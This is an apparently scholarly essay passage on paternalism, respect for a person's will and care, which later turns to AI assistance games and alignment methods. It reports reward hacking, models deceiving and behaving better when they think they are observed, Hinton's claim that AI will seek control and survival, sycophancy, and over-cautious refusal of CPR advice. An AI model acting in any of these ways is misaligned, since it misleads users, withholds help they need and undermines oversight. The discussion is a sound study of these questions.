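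This doctor does what Bob wants because Bob wants it, yet still fails to respect his will. Groll explains this by distinguishing two ways in which a person's will can settle what someone else does. The doctor treats Bob's will as what Groll calls "substantially decisive" and Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, more clearly calls "substantively decisive". This means that Bob's will settles the matter because following it contributes to his good. The doctor should have treated it as structurally decisive, meaning that it settles the matter because the decision is Bob's. Bob's refusal is like an order that only he can give. It makes the benefits of the tube irrelevant to what the doctor may do, rather than outweighing them.

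Groll's other patient, Carl, needs the same tube and also refuses it. He is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and benefits, and believes in conspiracies involving his doctor, so somebody else has to decide for him. Groll disagrees with clinicians he heard at hospital ethics meetings, some of whom assumed that the wishes of a patient like Carl count for nothing, and others that they count in the same way as Bob's. Forcing treatment on Carl could cause him distress that outweighs the benefit, especially if the treatment needs his repeated cooperation, as dialysis does. Groll also suggests that having some say in one's own life may be good in itself, even for someone who can't make medical decisions. If these considerations outweigh the benefits of the tube, the person deciding for Carl should refuse it, and can properly say that she made the decision.

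People disagree about who is in Carl's position. Barclay reports that many disability advocates want to replace nearly all guardians' decisions with supported decisions, in which helpers explain the options and risks and the person makes the final choice. Barclay argues that for some people with profound lifelong disabilities, a guardian's decision can express more respect than a supported one. A 2019 law in the Australian state of Victoria tells guardians to follow the person's will and preferences unless this would cause serious harm. This gives the person's wishes great weight, but the guardian still makes the decision.

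Groll counts an act as paternalistic if someone does it for another person's good without treating that person's will as structurally decisive. This seems to make an unexpected birthday present paternalistic. He replies that friends usually have tacit permission to give each other presents, and that a friend withdraws this permission if the giver keeps buying her things she hates.

Ana is competent, like Bob. If she asks a helper to cancel her refill, and he does it only because he has worked out that obeying her will do her more good than the tablets, he is treating her like Carl. She may never notice this unless her doctor finds that the tablets work twice as well as he thought, and the helper therefore stops obeying her.

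### When the other person knows better

Concern for someone's welfare can by itself lead a carer to defer to that person, if the person is the better judge of it. Computer scientists have used a simple model to work out when this happens. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only goal is to benefit a human, but which is unsure what the human values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game in which Nature first picks the value of the action, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. Games in which a machine and a human both aim at the human's good, but only the human knows what it is, are called assistance games.

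Suppose Ana's helper is thinking of signing her up for an afternoon choir. He believes there is a 0.6 chance that she would love it, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −10. If he signs her up without asking, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If he asks, and she knows perfectly well whether she would like it, she will say yes in the good case and no in the bad one. The expected value is then

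0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the helper should ask. He has reason to ask even if he doesn't believe Ana has any right to decide, because her answer is useful information about what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this position never does worse by waiting for the human to decide, as long as the human chooses rationally. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

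Now suppose Ana gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the choir would be good or bad for her. Asking is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4 this equals 2, so the helper no longer has a reason to ask. If she errs more often than that, he will do her more good by signing her up without asking.

The same calculation works for other levels of confidence. Let p be the helper's probability that the choir would be good for Ana, and suppose it is above one half. Signing her up without asking is worth 20p − 10, and asking is worth 10p − 10e. The two are equal when e = 1 − p, which is the helper's chance of being wrong if he signs her up without asking. So he asks only if he thinks Ana is less likely to be mistaken than he is.

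| Helper's confidence that the act is good for Ana | Value of acting at once | Value of asking if Ana never errs | Error rate at which he stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

Therefore, the better a helper knows Ana, the less reason he has to consult her. A helper who is 99% confident that he is right would not consult anyone who made mistakes more than 1% of the time, and on these assumptions that person would usually be better off as a result.

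A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the value of the action form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how fast the human's chance of approving the action rises with its value to her, and E[π′] is the average of π′ over the values the robot thinks possible. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. Waiting helps when the robot is very unsure and her decisions respond to what is good for her. If her decisions had nothing to do with her good, π′ would be zero and waiting could only do harm, because she would in effect be switching the robot off at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless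 car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler isn't a good judge, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

Making the helper less sure of himself may preserve deference, but if he is much less confident than his evidence warrants, he will often fail to do things that would benefit Ana. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when there are more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human's decision is the only source of information in their model. A robot that could learn about the human's values in some other way might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

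A more promising approach counts being consulted as part of Ana's good. If the helper is 90% confident and being bypassed would itself make her worse off by 3, acting at once is worth 5 instead of 8. He will then keep asking until her error rate reaches 0.4 rather than 0.1, but her will is still only substantively decisive. If the stakes were ten times as high and the harm of being bypassed stayed at 3, he would stop asking once her error rate reached 0.13.

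### The standing to make demands

Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) describes another way a person's will can matter. If a man is standing on your foot, you could appeal to his sympathy, so that he sees your pain as something bad that he can stop. That would give him a reason to move, and would give anyone else who could end the pain a reason to help. Or you could demand that he get off because it is your foot. The reason this gives him depends on your authority to make the demand, and he can't dismiss it by showing that his weight isn't hurting you much.

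Other people may have as much reason as Ana to want her dizziness to stop, but they don't have her standing to cancel the refill. Her neighbour might know as much about the tablets as she does, but the helper could properly ignore the neighbour's instruction to cancel them.

Groll's idea of a structurally decisive will draws on Darwall and Joseph Raz, who disagreed about where authority comes from. Raz held, roughly, that one person has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons he already has by following that person's directions than by using his own judgment. Darwall objected that this grants authority to people who don't have it. A brilliant investor isn't entitled to give strangers orders about their savings just because they would be richer if they obeyed. Similarly, if authority depended on being the better judge, Ana would lose hers to any helper with better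 medical judgment.

It is less clear how far a person's authority over her own good extends. Groll compares two employers. Eleanor wants to ban trans fats from the company canteen for her employees' health. They all object, though without particularly good reasons, and she imposes the ban anyway. Zella's employees ask for the same ban because they think it will be good for them. She agrees that it will be and introduces it, without thinking she needs their permission. Neither employer treats the employees' will as binding, but only Eleanor seems to have done wrong. So it can't always be wrong to act for competent people's good on one's own judgment.

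Groll suggests that Eleanor goes wrong because she acts partly from the belief that her employees won't use the good judgment they are capable of. Carl, by contrast, lacks the capacity to judge this question, so the person deciding for him isn't accusing him of failing to use it.

The calculation about the choir ignores this distinction. By that calculation, if a toddler and a grown woman are both wrong 45% of the time, the helper should bypass them both. On Groll's account, the helper may bypass the toddler, but bypassing the woman because he expects her to choose badly is what makes paternalism wrong. Groll admits that he hasn't explained why this would be wrong when the expectation is correct.

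Seana Shiffrin offered part of an explanation in a 2000 article. She holds that people act paternalistically when they substitute their judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is properly that person's to control, because they think their own judgment is better. They need not be aiming at the person's welfare. Suppose Ana gives £50 a month to a donkey sanctuary, and her helper secretly redirects the money to a more effective charity. He isn't trying to benefit Ana, but on Shiffrin's account he treats her paternalistically. Groll's definition doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to acts done for the person's own good.

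Shiffrin also thinks people can be paternalistic by declining to help. In an example that Barclay retells, someone refuses to help a friend build a bookcase because the friend asks for help too often and would gain confidence from building it alone. The refusal treats the friend as someone to train, even though it doesn't restrict the friend's liberty.

Shiffrin calls paternalism an "intrusion into and insult to" a person's range of agency. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, thinks that paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their ability to run their lives by their own reasoning. He argues that respect for this ability requires some deference even to people who use it imperfectly. Persuading them is compatible with that respect, since it leaves them to judge the reasons for themselves.

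Cholbi doesn't think this makes paternalism always wrong. How wrong it is depends on how deeply it intrudes, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. For example, a friend who wants a compulsive spender to be more frugal might insist on getting no birthday present from him, or might secretly disable the advertisements on his computer. Cholbi thinks the second intrudes more on the spender's will. Similarly, moving Ana's tablets next to the kettle without asking intrudes on her less than crushing them into her soup after she has decided to stop taking them.

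Cholbi's view is plausible for most everyday cases, but it again weighs a person's will against other considerations. Bob's refusal of the feeding tube would be a very weighty reason against operating, but an even greater benefit could in principle outweigh it. Groll says that a demand like Bob's rules out such weighing by the doctor. Someone who agrees with Groll about Bob can still use Cholbi's approach for smaller intrusions, such as where to put the tablets.

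### Scobie and Louise

Kyla Ebels-Duggan thinks that love already requires respect for a person's will, whereas the accounts so far have added it to care. In *Against Beneficence* (2008), she criticizes the view that to love someone is to act as their benefactor, using an example from Graham Greene's novel *The Heart of the Matter*. Scobie, a police officer in a West African colony, pities his wife, Louise, and feels responsible for her happiness. She longs to get away to South Africa, so he promises her the trip and borrows the money from a man suspected of smuggling. While she is away he begins an affair, and when she comes back he deceives her to spare her feelings. After his death, the reader learns that she had known about the affair all along.

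Scobie works hard for Louise's happiness and often gives her what she asks for. But he treats her wishes much as the doctor treated Bob's refusal, as facts to consider in managing her welfare. Ebels-Duggan thinks that this sort of love suits a parent and a small child, but that adults who love each other should instead share each other's ends, or aims. Scobie might have done better to take an interest in the poetry Louise loved.

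Tillman (2025), in *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*, describes two kinds of authority that lovers have on Ebels-Duggan's view. Selection authority means that when a woman chooses one worthwhile project over others, she gives her husband a reason to pursue it with her. Judgment authority means that he should treat her choice "as if it were evidence that the end is worthwhile". If she decides to move across the country for a new career, he has a reason to go with her and should start by assuming that she has chosen well. Both kinds of authority have limits, since he shouldn't help her do something immoral and may conclude that she has made a mistake.

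Ebels-Duggan also considers a man who loves a professional birdwatcher but sees no point in birdwatching. If he goes along only to please her, he risks treating her like a child whose game he is humouring. Tillman thinks Ebels-Duggan expects lovers to agree too much. He imagines Puck, who organizes political protests, and Sasha, who plays poker for a living. Each thinks the other's work is a waste of time or worse, but both value a relationship in which each can pursue what they care about. Tillman thinks their love would be poorer if either gave up their own work to join in the other's.

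A defender of benevolence can say that Scobie is bad at it. His pity is painful to him, and many of his lies spare him a difficult conversation as much as they spare Louise. A wiser benefactor would have seen that being lied to was bad for her and that she needed company more than a holiday. Benevolence also explains what to do when the other person has no good ends to share. A newborn baby has no projects, and a severely depressed man may have given up all of his. A woman who is drinking herself to death has an end that her husband shouldn't adopt. Ebels-Duggan can say that the woman's authority doesn't extend that far, but Ebels-Duggan still needs something like concern to explain why the husband should try to stop her.

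This is a good reply to the charge that benevolence makes people treat each other as Scobie treats Louise, but it doesn't deal with Bob's complaint. However much weight a wise benefactor gives to Louise's choices, the benefactor still treats them as part of her good and decides how much they count.

But sharing ends doesn't fully answer Bob's complaint either. Judgment authority treats a choice as evidence, which can be misleading. Selection authority gives the lover a reason to join in, but doesn't require him to stand aside when he is sure she is wrong about something that is hers to decide. Puck and Sasha seem to have more of the respect Bob wanted from his doctor, though neither shares the other's ends. That respect may have to come from something other than benevolence or shared projects, unless White is right that it can be derived from love.

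Many people think closeness at least excuses some paternalism. The philosopher David Enoch gives the example of his wife hiding the candy to protect him from his weak will. He thinks this would be much more objectionable if a distant colleague did it, because his wife has a special obligation to promote his well-being. In *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, Bengtson and Midtgaard reply that therapists and paramedics also have special obligations to help people without being close to them. And a stronger duty to help someone doesn't show that paternalism is a permissible way to do it. Closeness might also strengthen the duty to respect a person's autonomy, which would explain why someone might be angrier with a partner than with a doctor for signing them up for a gym.

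Bengtson and Midtgaard suspect that consent explains part of the common view. This seems right in the candy case. If Enoch has asked his wife to hide the candy, or they both understand that he would like her to, she is carrying out his decision. If he has told her to stop, being married to him gives her little excuse to keep hiding it.

### Deference without care

Thomas Hill describes the opposite failing in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). His "deferential wife" devotes herself to serving her husband. She wears what he likes, entertains the guests he chooses and moves to a new city for his job, treating her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. She is content and believes this is a woman's proper role. Hill thinks her fault is that she doesn't understand or properly value her own rights. She could defer just as often without being servile if she knew she was entitled to refuse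 and had good reasons to give way.

Sicilia (2026) argues in *Love, Fairness, and Sharing a Life* that giving up something for a partner is especially admirable when a person could have claimed it as her fair share. If she never had a claim to it, or doesn't think she had, it is harder to see her as generous. Sicilia accepts that selfless love may be one ideal, but defends another in which partners share a life and care about treating each other fairly.

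The deferential wife also defers on too many questions. Bob's will settles whether a doctor operates on Bob, but the husband's will doesn't settle who his wife's friends should be or whether she should leave her city, so she can disagree without denying him any authority. Agreeing with everything doesn't benefit him either. If his doctor tells him to stop drinking and he asks for another bottle of whisky, her deference gives her no reason to say anything. She may still hesitate, but out of love and worry rather than deference.

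Deference is more dangerous when someone asks for help in harming himself. Suppose a young man who has been cutting himself asks his flatmate to buy him some blades. A flatmate who only deferred to him would buy them. Most people would think the flatmate should refuse, stay with him, ask what has happened and help him find treatment.

On Groll's account, the flatmate can refuse without disobeying an order. Bob's authority to reject an operation doesn't let him require one, since a surgeon may have her own reasons for not performing it. Similarly, the young man can't oblige anyone to go shopping for him. But the flatmate refuses because he doesn't want his friend to get hurt. Shiffrin's bookcase example suggests that refusing help for this sort of reason can be paternalistic, even when the helper is free to refuse.

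The flatmate could say that he is refusing as a matter of conscience, which Shiffrin distinguishes from paternalism, or that his friend is too distressed to decide for himself. Either might be true, but the refusal would seem right even if neither were, so it is probably better to accept that it is paternalistic but justified. It prevents serious harm, and it intrudes on the friend much less than locking him in his room would. Cholbi's view that paternalism counts against an act without always making it wrong explains this better than an absolute ban would.

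### Changing the order, then changing the good

Ana mostly asks for things that are good for her, so a helper who does what is good for her and one who obeys her will usually do the same things. One way to tell them apart is to change what she asks for without changing what is good for her, and then do the reverse.

Suppose Ana tells her helper on Monday to renew the refill, and on Tuesday, though the risks and her dizziness have not changed, tells him to cancel it. An obedient helper does as she says on both days. A helper who cares only about her welfare, and still thinks the tablets are worth taking, renews the refill on Monday and does not cancel it on Tuesday, unless overruling her would upset her so much that it did more harm than good. A helper who cares about her and also accepts that the decision is hers follows both orders, but tells her on Tuesday that he thinks she is making a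 mistake.

Next, suppose she gives the order to cancel in two situations. In one, the tablets protect her from a stroke. In the other, her doctor has found that they do nothing for her.

| Helper | Her order changes, her good stays the same | Her good changes, her order stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Only obeys | Does what each order says | Cancels in the same way both times |
| Only serves her welfare | Renews both times | Cancels only if the tablets are useless |
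| Cares and accepts her authority | Does what each order says, but argues against cancelling | Cancels both times, but tries harder to help her if the tablets work |

An observer who recorded only whether the refill went through could not tell the helper who cares about Ana and accepts her authority from the obedient one. But the caring helper acts differently depending on whether the tablets work. If they do, he makes sure Ana knows the figures before he cancels the refill, offers to ask the doctor about other treatments, and checks on her the following week. If they don't, he just cancels it. The obedient helper has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

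An order can change what is good for the person who gives it, and the test has to account for this. Overruling Ana may hurt her, and a new order may reveal something about her that her helper didn't know. Using a slip of the pen as the test case avoids both problems. If she means to write "renew" and writes "cancel", neither her good nor her decision has changed. A helper who follows her words will cancel the refill. A helper who cares about her will suspect a mistake and ask, and so will one who respects her authority, since he respects her decision.

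A further change to the case distinguishes a helper who accepts Ana's authority from one who only gives her wishes a lot of weight. Suppose that stopping the tablets raised her risk of a stroke to 60%, and that she understood this and still told her helper to cancel the refill. Both helpers might have cancelled it when the risk was 20%. At 60%, the one who weighs her wishes against her health may start renewing it behind her back. The one who accepts her authority will argue with her for longer, and perhaps ask her to talk to her doctor once more, but he will cancel it if she doesn't change her mind.

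## Machines built or trained to care about people

The helper who only obeys cancels Ana's refill whether or not the tablets work. Technology companies mostly picture an intelligent machine as this kind of helper, an assistant that does what its owner says. Hinton thinks this will stop working once the assistant is much more intelligent than its owner.

### Hinton's mother and baby

In August 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that keeping AI systems submissive would not work. He compared them to an adult who controls a three-year-old by offering candy (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). He thinks capable systems will seek control and try to survive, because both help with almost any goal. He proposes instead building "maternal instincts" into them. He called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing controlled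 by a less intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

He gave more detail that December, in an interview published in Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said that evolution built a good deal into mothers: a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being nice to it, and she genuinely cares about it. These are three different motives. Distress at the crying is sympathy of Hume's kind, and she could relieve it with earplugs, without helping the baby. The hormonal reward gives her something to gain, like the gifts that keep Becker's selfish son helpful. Only the third motive is concern for the baby's own sake, as Frankfurt describes it.

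Hinton argued that a machine able to rewrite its own code could remove its concern for people but wouldn't want to. Most mothers, he said, would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off, because they know it would be bad for the baby. This is a good argument about a mother who cares about her baby, but a mother who only wanted the baby's crying to stop would accept at once. Whether the argument applies to a machine therefore depends on which motive its developers manage to copy, and distress and reward look easier to build than concern.

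The argument also covers only a deliberate decision to stop caring. A machine might weaken its concern by accident while rewriting itself to work faster, or build a successor that lacks it. By October 2026 Hinton himself was questioning whether developers could create a protective disposition that would last in a system able to change its own code. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) relays a news agency's report of his remarks, made at a science festival in Tenerife. They are compatible with what he said in December, because a system that truly cared might try to go on caring even if nobody knows how to build one. Hinton had admitted in 2025 that he didn't know how to do it technically.

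He doesn't think that current systems have any such concern. In September 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quoted him as saying that their main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He imagined telling a system to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people had asked for less carbon dioxide in order to have a better world to live in. But the smart system could reach that conclusion just by interpreting the instruction well, without caring about people. A helper can likewise notice that Ana wrote "cancel" when she meant "renew" without caring how her life goes.

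Hinton also said that even a very benevolent machine would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done. The comparison with a baby is a little misleading here, because a baby controls its mother only in the sense that its crying moves her to act. It has no authority over her and can't refuse a vaccination. If all went well, people in Hinton's future would be well looked after, but nothing they said would be binding. Hinton accepts this, and told Zhao that the heads of technology companies won't like a plan in which "we're the babies".

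The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to it at the same conference in Las Vegas. Egan quotes her call for AI "that preserves human dignity and human agency", and her view that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. Her objection is close to Bob's complaint about the doctor who weighed up his refusal. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, said it would be smarter to build collaborative relationships between people and machines than to instil human values in the machines. The relationship he proposes is closer to that of Ebels-Duggan's lovers, who share each other's ends, than to that of a mother and her child.

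Hinton can reply that people will be unable to insist on what Li describes. Whether he is right depends partly on whether the mother and baby are the only model. Bob's doctors know far more medicine than he does, and they still obey his refusal. A solicitor follows the instructions of a confused but competent client. But in these cases other capable people enforce the rules, and Hinton thinks people could not enforce rules on superintelligent machines. He told Zhao that only other AI mothers could restrain a rogue one.

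### Rewards, goals and approval

Anyone following Hinton's advice would have to start from existing training methods. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, traces three of them and argues that each sets up a different relation between machine and person.

In reinforcement learning, which dates from the late 1970s, a designer writes a reward function that gives a number to each combination of situation and action. The system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Christian compares the designer to a manager whose subordinate tends to find loopholes in the incentives the manager sets. In the 1990s two students built a football-playing system and rewarded it with a fraction of a goal for taking possession of the ball. It learned to take possession many times a second by vibrating its paddle beside the ball. In 2016 a boat-racing system rewarded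 for scoring points left the course and circled a harbour where point-scoring items kept reappearing.

Parents make the same mistake. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and then found her forcing water on him so that he would need to go more often. Christian points out that in a family the carer sets the incentives, as a short-term tactic within a relationship that rests on something else. A machine trained this way is supposed to be the carer, but it is also the one being trained with incentives, as the daughter was.

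Around 2000, researchers developed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what a person does, infers the reward function the person seems to be pursuing, and adopts it. A team at Stanford used the method to train a model helicopter to do stunts by watching expert pilots. Christian compares the system and the person to an apprentice and a teacher, and sees the beginnings of care in their relation. Children as young as eighteen months do something similar when they open a door for an adult whose hands are full. The method also resembles Noddings's motivational displacement. Designers have to be careful about whose ends the machine adopts. If it sees Ana reach for her coffee, its goal should be for Ana to have coffee, not for itself to have some.

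Christian explains why this falls short of care. The machine can learn only what people are able to show it, and the people who most need help may be the least able to show it anything. Carers also give help that nobody has asked for or demonstrated, and sometimes refuse requests. A system that took a compulsive gambler's behaviour as a guide to his goals would help him gamble. These problems are familiar from accounts that equate a person's good with what he wants at the moment.

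The third method trains a machine on people's choices between examples of its behavior, so it needs neither a formula nor a demonstration. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which they couldn't define in numbers or perform with a joystick. They showed a person two video clips at a time and asked which looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred choices, made over about an hour, the robot could do neat backflips. Developers then applied the method to language. Paid raters compare two answers, a "reward model" is trained to predict which one they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Christian says the chatbot in effect gives the answer a focus group would most approve of, and calls this "a sort of democratic notion of care, for better or worse".

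Christian thinks the three methods have moved closer to care, at least in some ways. The last step seems to me to bring them no closer. The apprentice tried to serve the person in front of it, while the chatbot serves the tastes of people who have never met the user. A paid rater who has a few minutes to compare two answers is also a poor substitute for Smith's impartial spectator.

None of the methods settles when a machine should refuse. Christian considers several reasons a parent might have for stopping a child: the parent's own goals, the child's later gratitude as an adult, the child's higher goals, and what is actually good for the child. He cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's finding that wanting and liking depend on separate systems in the brain. A video service has plenty of data on what people click and how long they watch, but much less on whether staying up to watch did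 them any good.

He also draws a warning from E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live in small underground rooms and a Machine meets their needs. In an extreme case of a carer making people fit the care available, the Machine's keepers kill babies who look too strong, on the grounds that an athlete would have longed for trees and rivers and never been happy there.

### Coupling one agent to another

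Some researchers have tried to build in sympathy directly instead of hoping that concern will emerge from rewards or ratings. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man (2024) simulated agents with internal states, such as an energy level, that each agent learned to keep within healthy bounds. To compare two kinds of empathy, they let some agents observe a partner's internal state and coupled other agents' own states to their partner's, so that these agents ran low when the partner did.

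In all three of the simple environments that Yoshida and Man tested, agents helped their partners only when a coupling made the partner's hunger partly their own. Without it, an agent that had food and could see its partner starving had no reason to share. This supports Bloom's point that understanding other people's minds does not guarantee kindness. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Man added a step very close to Hume's account. The agents learned to infer a partner's state from its outward expression, relying on the partner's similarity to themselves.

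These agents have linked utilities, and the experiments show that the link can lead an agent to help when helping is how it gets relief. The experimenters fixed the link, so no agent could cut it, and simple environments offer few opportunities to look away. A more capable agent might find the same ways to stop minding that were open to Ana's helper.

Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) tried something closer to Cialdini's oneness. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, they tested whether they could reduce deception by training language models on pairs of matching prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else, until both prompts produced similar internal activity. In the main test scenario, a man called Bob plans to steal one of two objects, and the model would rather he took the cheap one. The model can tell him which room holds the expensive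 object or mislead him.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 2.7% |

The models lost little or none of their general ability. The effects are large for such a simple change, but the test measures honesty and not whether anyone ends up better off, and the honest answer in it helps a burglar. Treating others as oneself also brings back the problem of the monk in his bare cell. A helper that represented Ana just as it represented itself would still need to keep track of differences between them, such as which of them takes the tablets.

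### Giving a machine a stake in people

A machine might also look after people because its own future depended on theirs. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes training AI systems in a constructed worldview called Simulation Theology. In this worldview, the universe is a computer simulation, and whoever runs it uses human lives as training data, much as engineers train robots in simulated worlds. If humanity died out or stopped producing valuable data, the operator would probably end the simulation, and the AI with it.

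Habdank wants the worldview to give an AI a purpose, a personal stake and an observer who sees everything. Habdank includes the observer because of evidence that models behave differently when they think someone is watching. In stress tests of 16 models, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real. The worldview also requires the AI to protect free will and variety, because coerced or uniform lives would make poor data. Habdank presents the proposal as a hypothesis and suggests experiments to test whether the purpose, stake and observer work better together than separately.

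The stake makes the AI like the landlord who mends the boiler. It would have no reason to help once it stopped believing the story, and a highly intelligent system might well stop believing it. The story also doesn't obviously give the AI a reason to be kind. Habdank imagines that the operator wants minds that are resilient under adversity, and an AI that took this seriously could conclude that Ana's dizziness was useful. Habdank does require that harming people be against the AI's own interests, but accepts that the AI might still protect mainly the people it considers most valuable, which would need testing.

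Machines might also really depend on people. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat us kindly because they would need us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a mathematical model in which AI systems are lineages that copy themselves and compete for resources. An "aligned" copy uses some of its resources to help people, while a "self-directed" copy uses all of them to reproduce. Helping therefore leaves less for reproduction, and if its benefits reach people in general, rival lineages that don't help gain just as much from a prosperous humanity.

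Lo and Zhao find that helping can still pay as a kind of insurance. Copies of the same system share software and hardware, so one failure can disable them all, and people may then prefer to restore the ones that helped them. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. In a normal period, a self-directed copy leaves three successors and an aligned copy leaves two. One period in four brings a shared failure, after which people restore every aligned copy but only a fraction s of the self-directed ones. If a share f of the lineage's copies are aligned, its average growth, in logarithms because growth compounds, is

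¾ × log(3 − f) + ¼ × log(s + (1 − s) × f)

If s is zero, a lineage with no aligned copies dies out at the first failure. For s up to one half, growth is highest when f = 3(1 − 2s) / (4(1 − s)).

| Fraction of self-directed copies restored (s) | Share of aligned copies that selection favours (f) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 25% |
| 0.5 or more | 0% |

The fraction s rises when people can't tell which copies helped them or when AI systems become able to restore themselves. In Lo and Zhao's full model, no alignment survives if people target their help too inaccurately or the systems are too autonomous. Either can happen gradually. A growing AI population can spread a limited amount of human help too thinly to matter. People may also stop checking which systems deserve restoring, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.

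Even when selection favours some alignment, it may not favour enough for humanity to survive. If half the copies in a lineage help people, the other half may still do more harm than the first half does good. In the model, AI systems' dependence on people still gives people some protection. If the systems can't restore themselves, they weaken as the human population shrinks, so they never drive that population to zero.

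The model bears on Hinton's appeal to evolution, though it does not describe what any machine wants. A mother who protects her baby passes on the disposition to protect babies, because the baby inherits it. But when a machine looks after Ana, this leads to more machines like it only if somebody notices and responds. If Lo and Zhao are right, people would have to keep rewarding machines for maternal behaviour, just as Becker's parent has to keep adjusting the gifts.

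### What developers ask of their models

Two developers have published long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Habdank quotes its aim of training Claude "at the level of identity, character, values, and personality", rather than giving it instructions without reasons. Anthropic writes that Claude should help people because it cares about them and about humanity, and should not value obedience for its own sake. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as the immediate request. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good, not out of compulsion. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

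This is the language of robust concern, with a good deal of deference added. Anthropic tells Claude to respect decisions that are the user's to make. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. If Claude ran Ana's errands, it would probably tell her that it was worried and then cancel the refill. But it would first weigh her will against her welfare, so her will would count heavily without automatically deciding the matter. Companies that build products on Claude can also restrict what it does for users, but Anthropic does not let them turn it against users' basic interests.

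OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions published in 2025, bases the assistant's goals on instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developers who build on its models, then those from users. The assistant may pursue only goals that follow from this chain of command and from the Spec itself. It should bear in mind that it exists to benefit users and humanity, but it should not set out to benefit humanity on its own initiative. If a request clearly conflicts with a user's long-term goals or wellbeing, the assistant should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision.

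The two documents would probably lead to the same result for Ana's refill, but for different reasons. Anthropic wants Claude to follow instructions largely because it cares about the person giving them, while OpenAI allows the assistant's concern for a user to rest largely on the Spec's instructions.

Giving a model written aims doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six companies with 2,360 prompts. When another copy of the same model was the judge, Anthropic's model met its company's own guidelines 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The models are old, and Anthropic's guidelines were an earlier constitution from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

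OpenAI's guideline on imminent danger required the assistant to admit its lack of training and offer only generic advice. Judges marked down several models for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency. The judges applied the guideline's wording correctly, but anyone who cared about the person who needed CPR would have preferred the instructions.

### Pleasing the user

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter people and agree with them. This went against OpenAI's own Model Spec, and Ahmed and colleagues report that the company blamed how it had weighted different feedback signals. Training on approval makes such a mistake easy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that human raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one,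 and that reward models trained on their choices sometimes score the agreeable answer higher too.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied how sycophancy affects users. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

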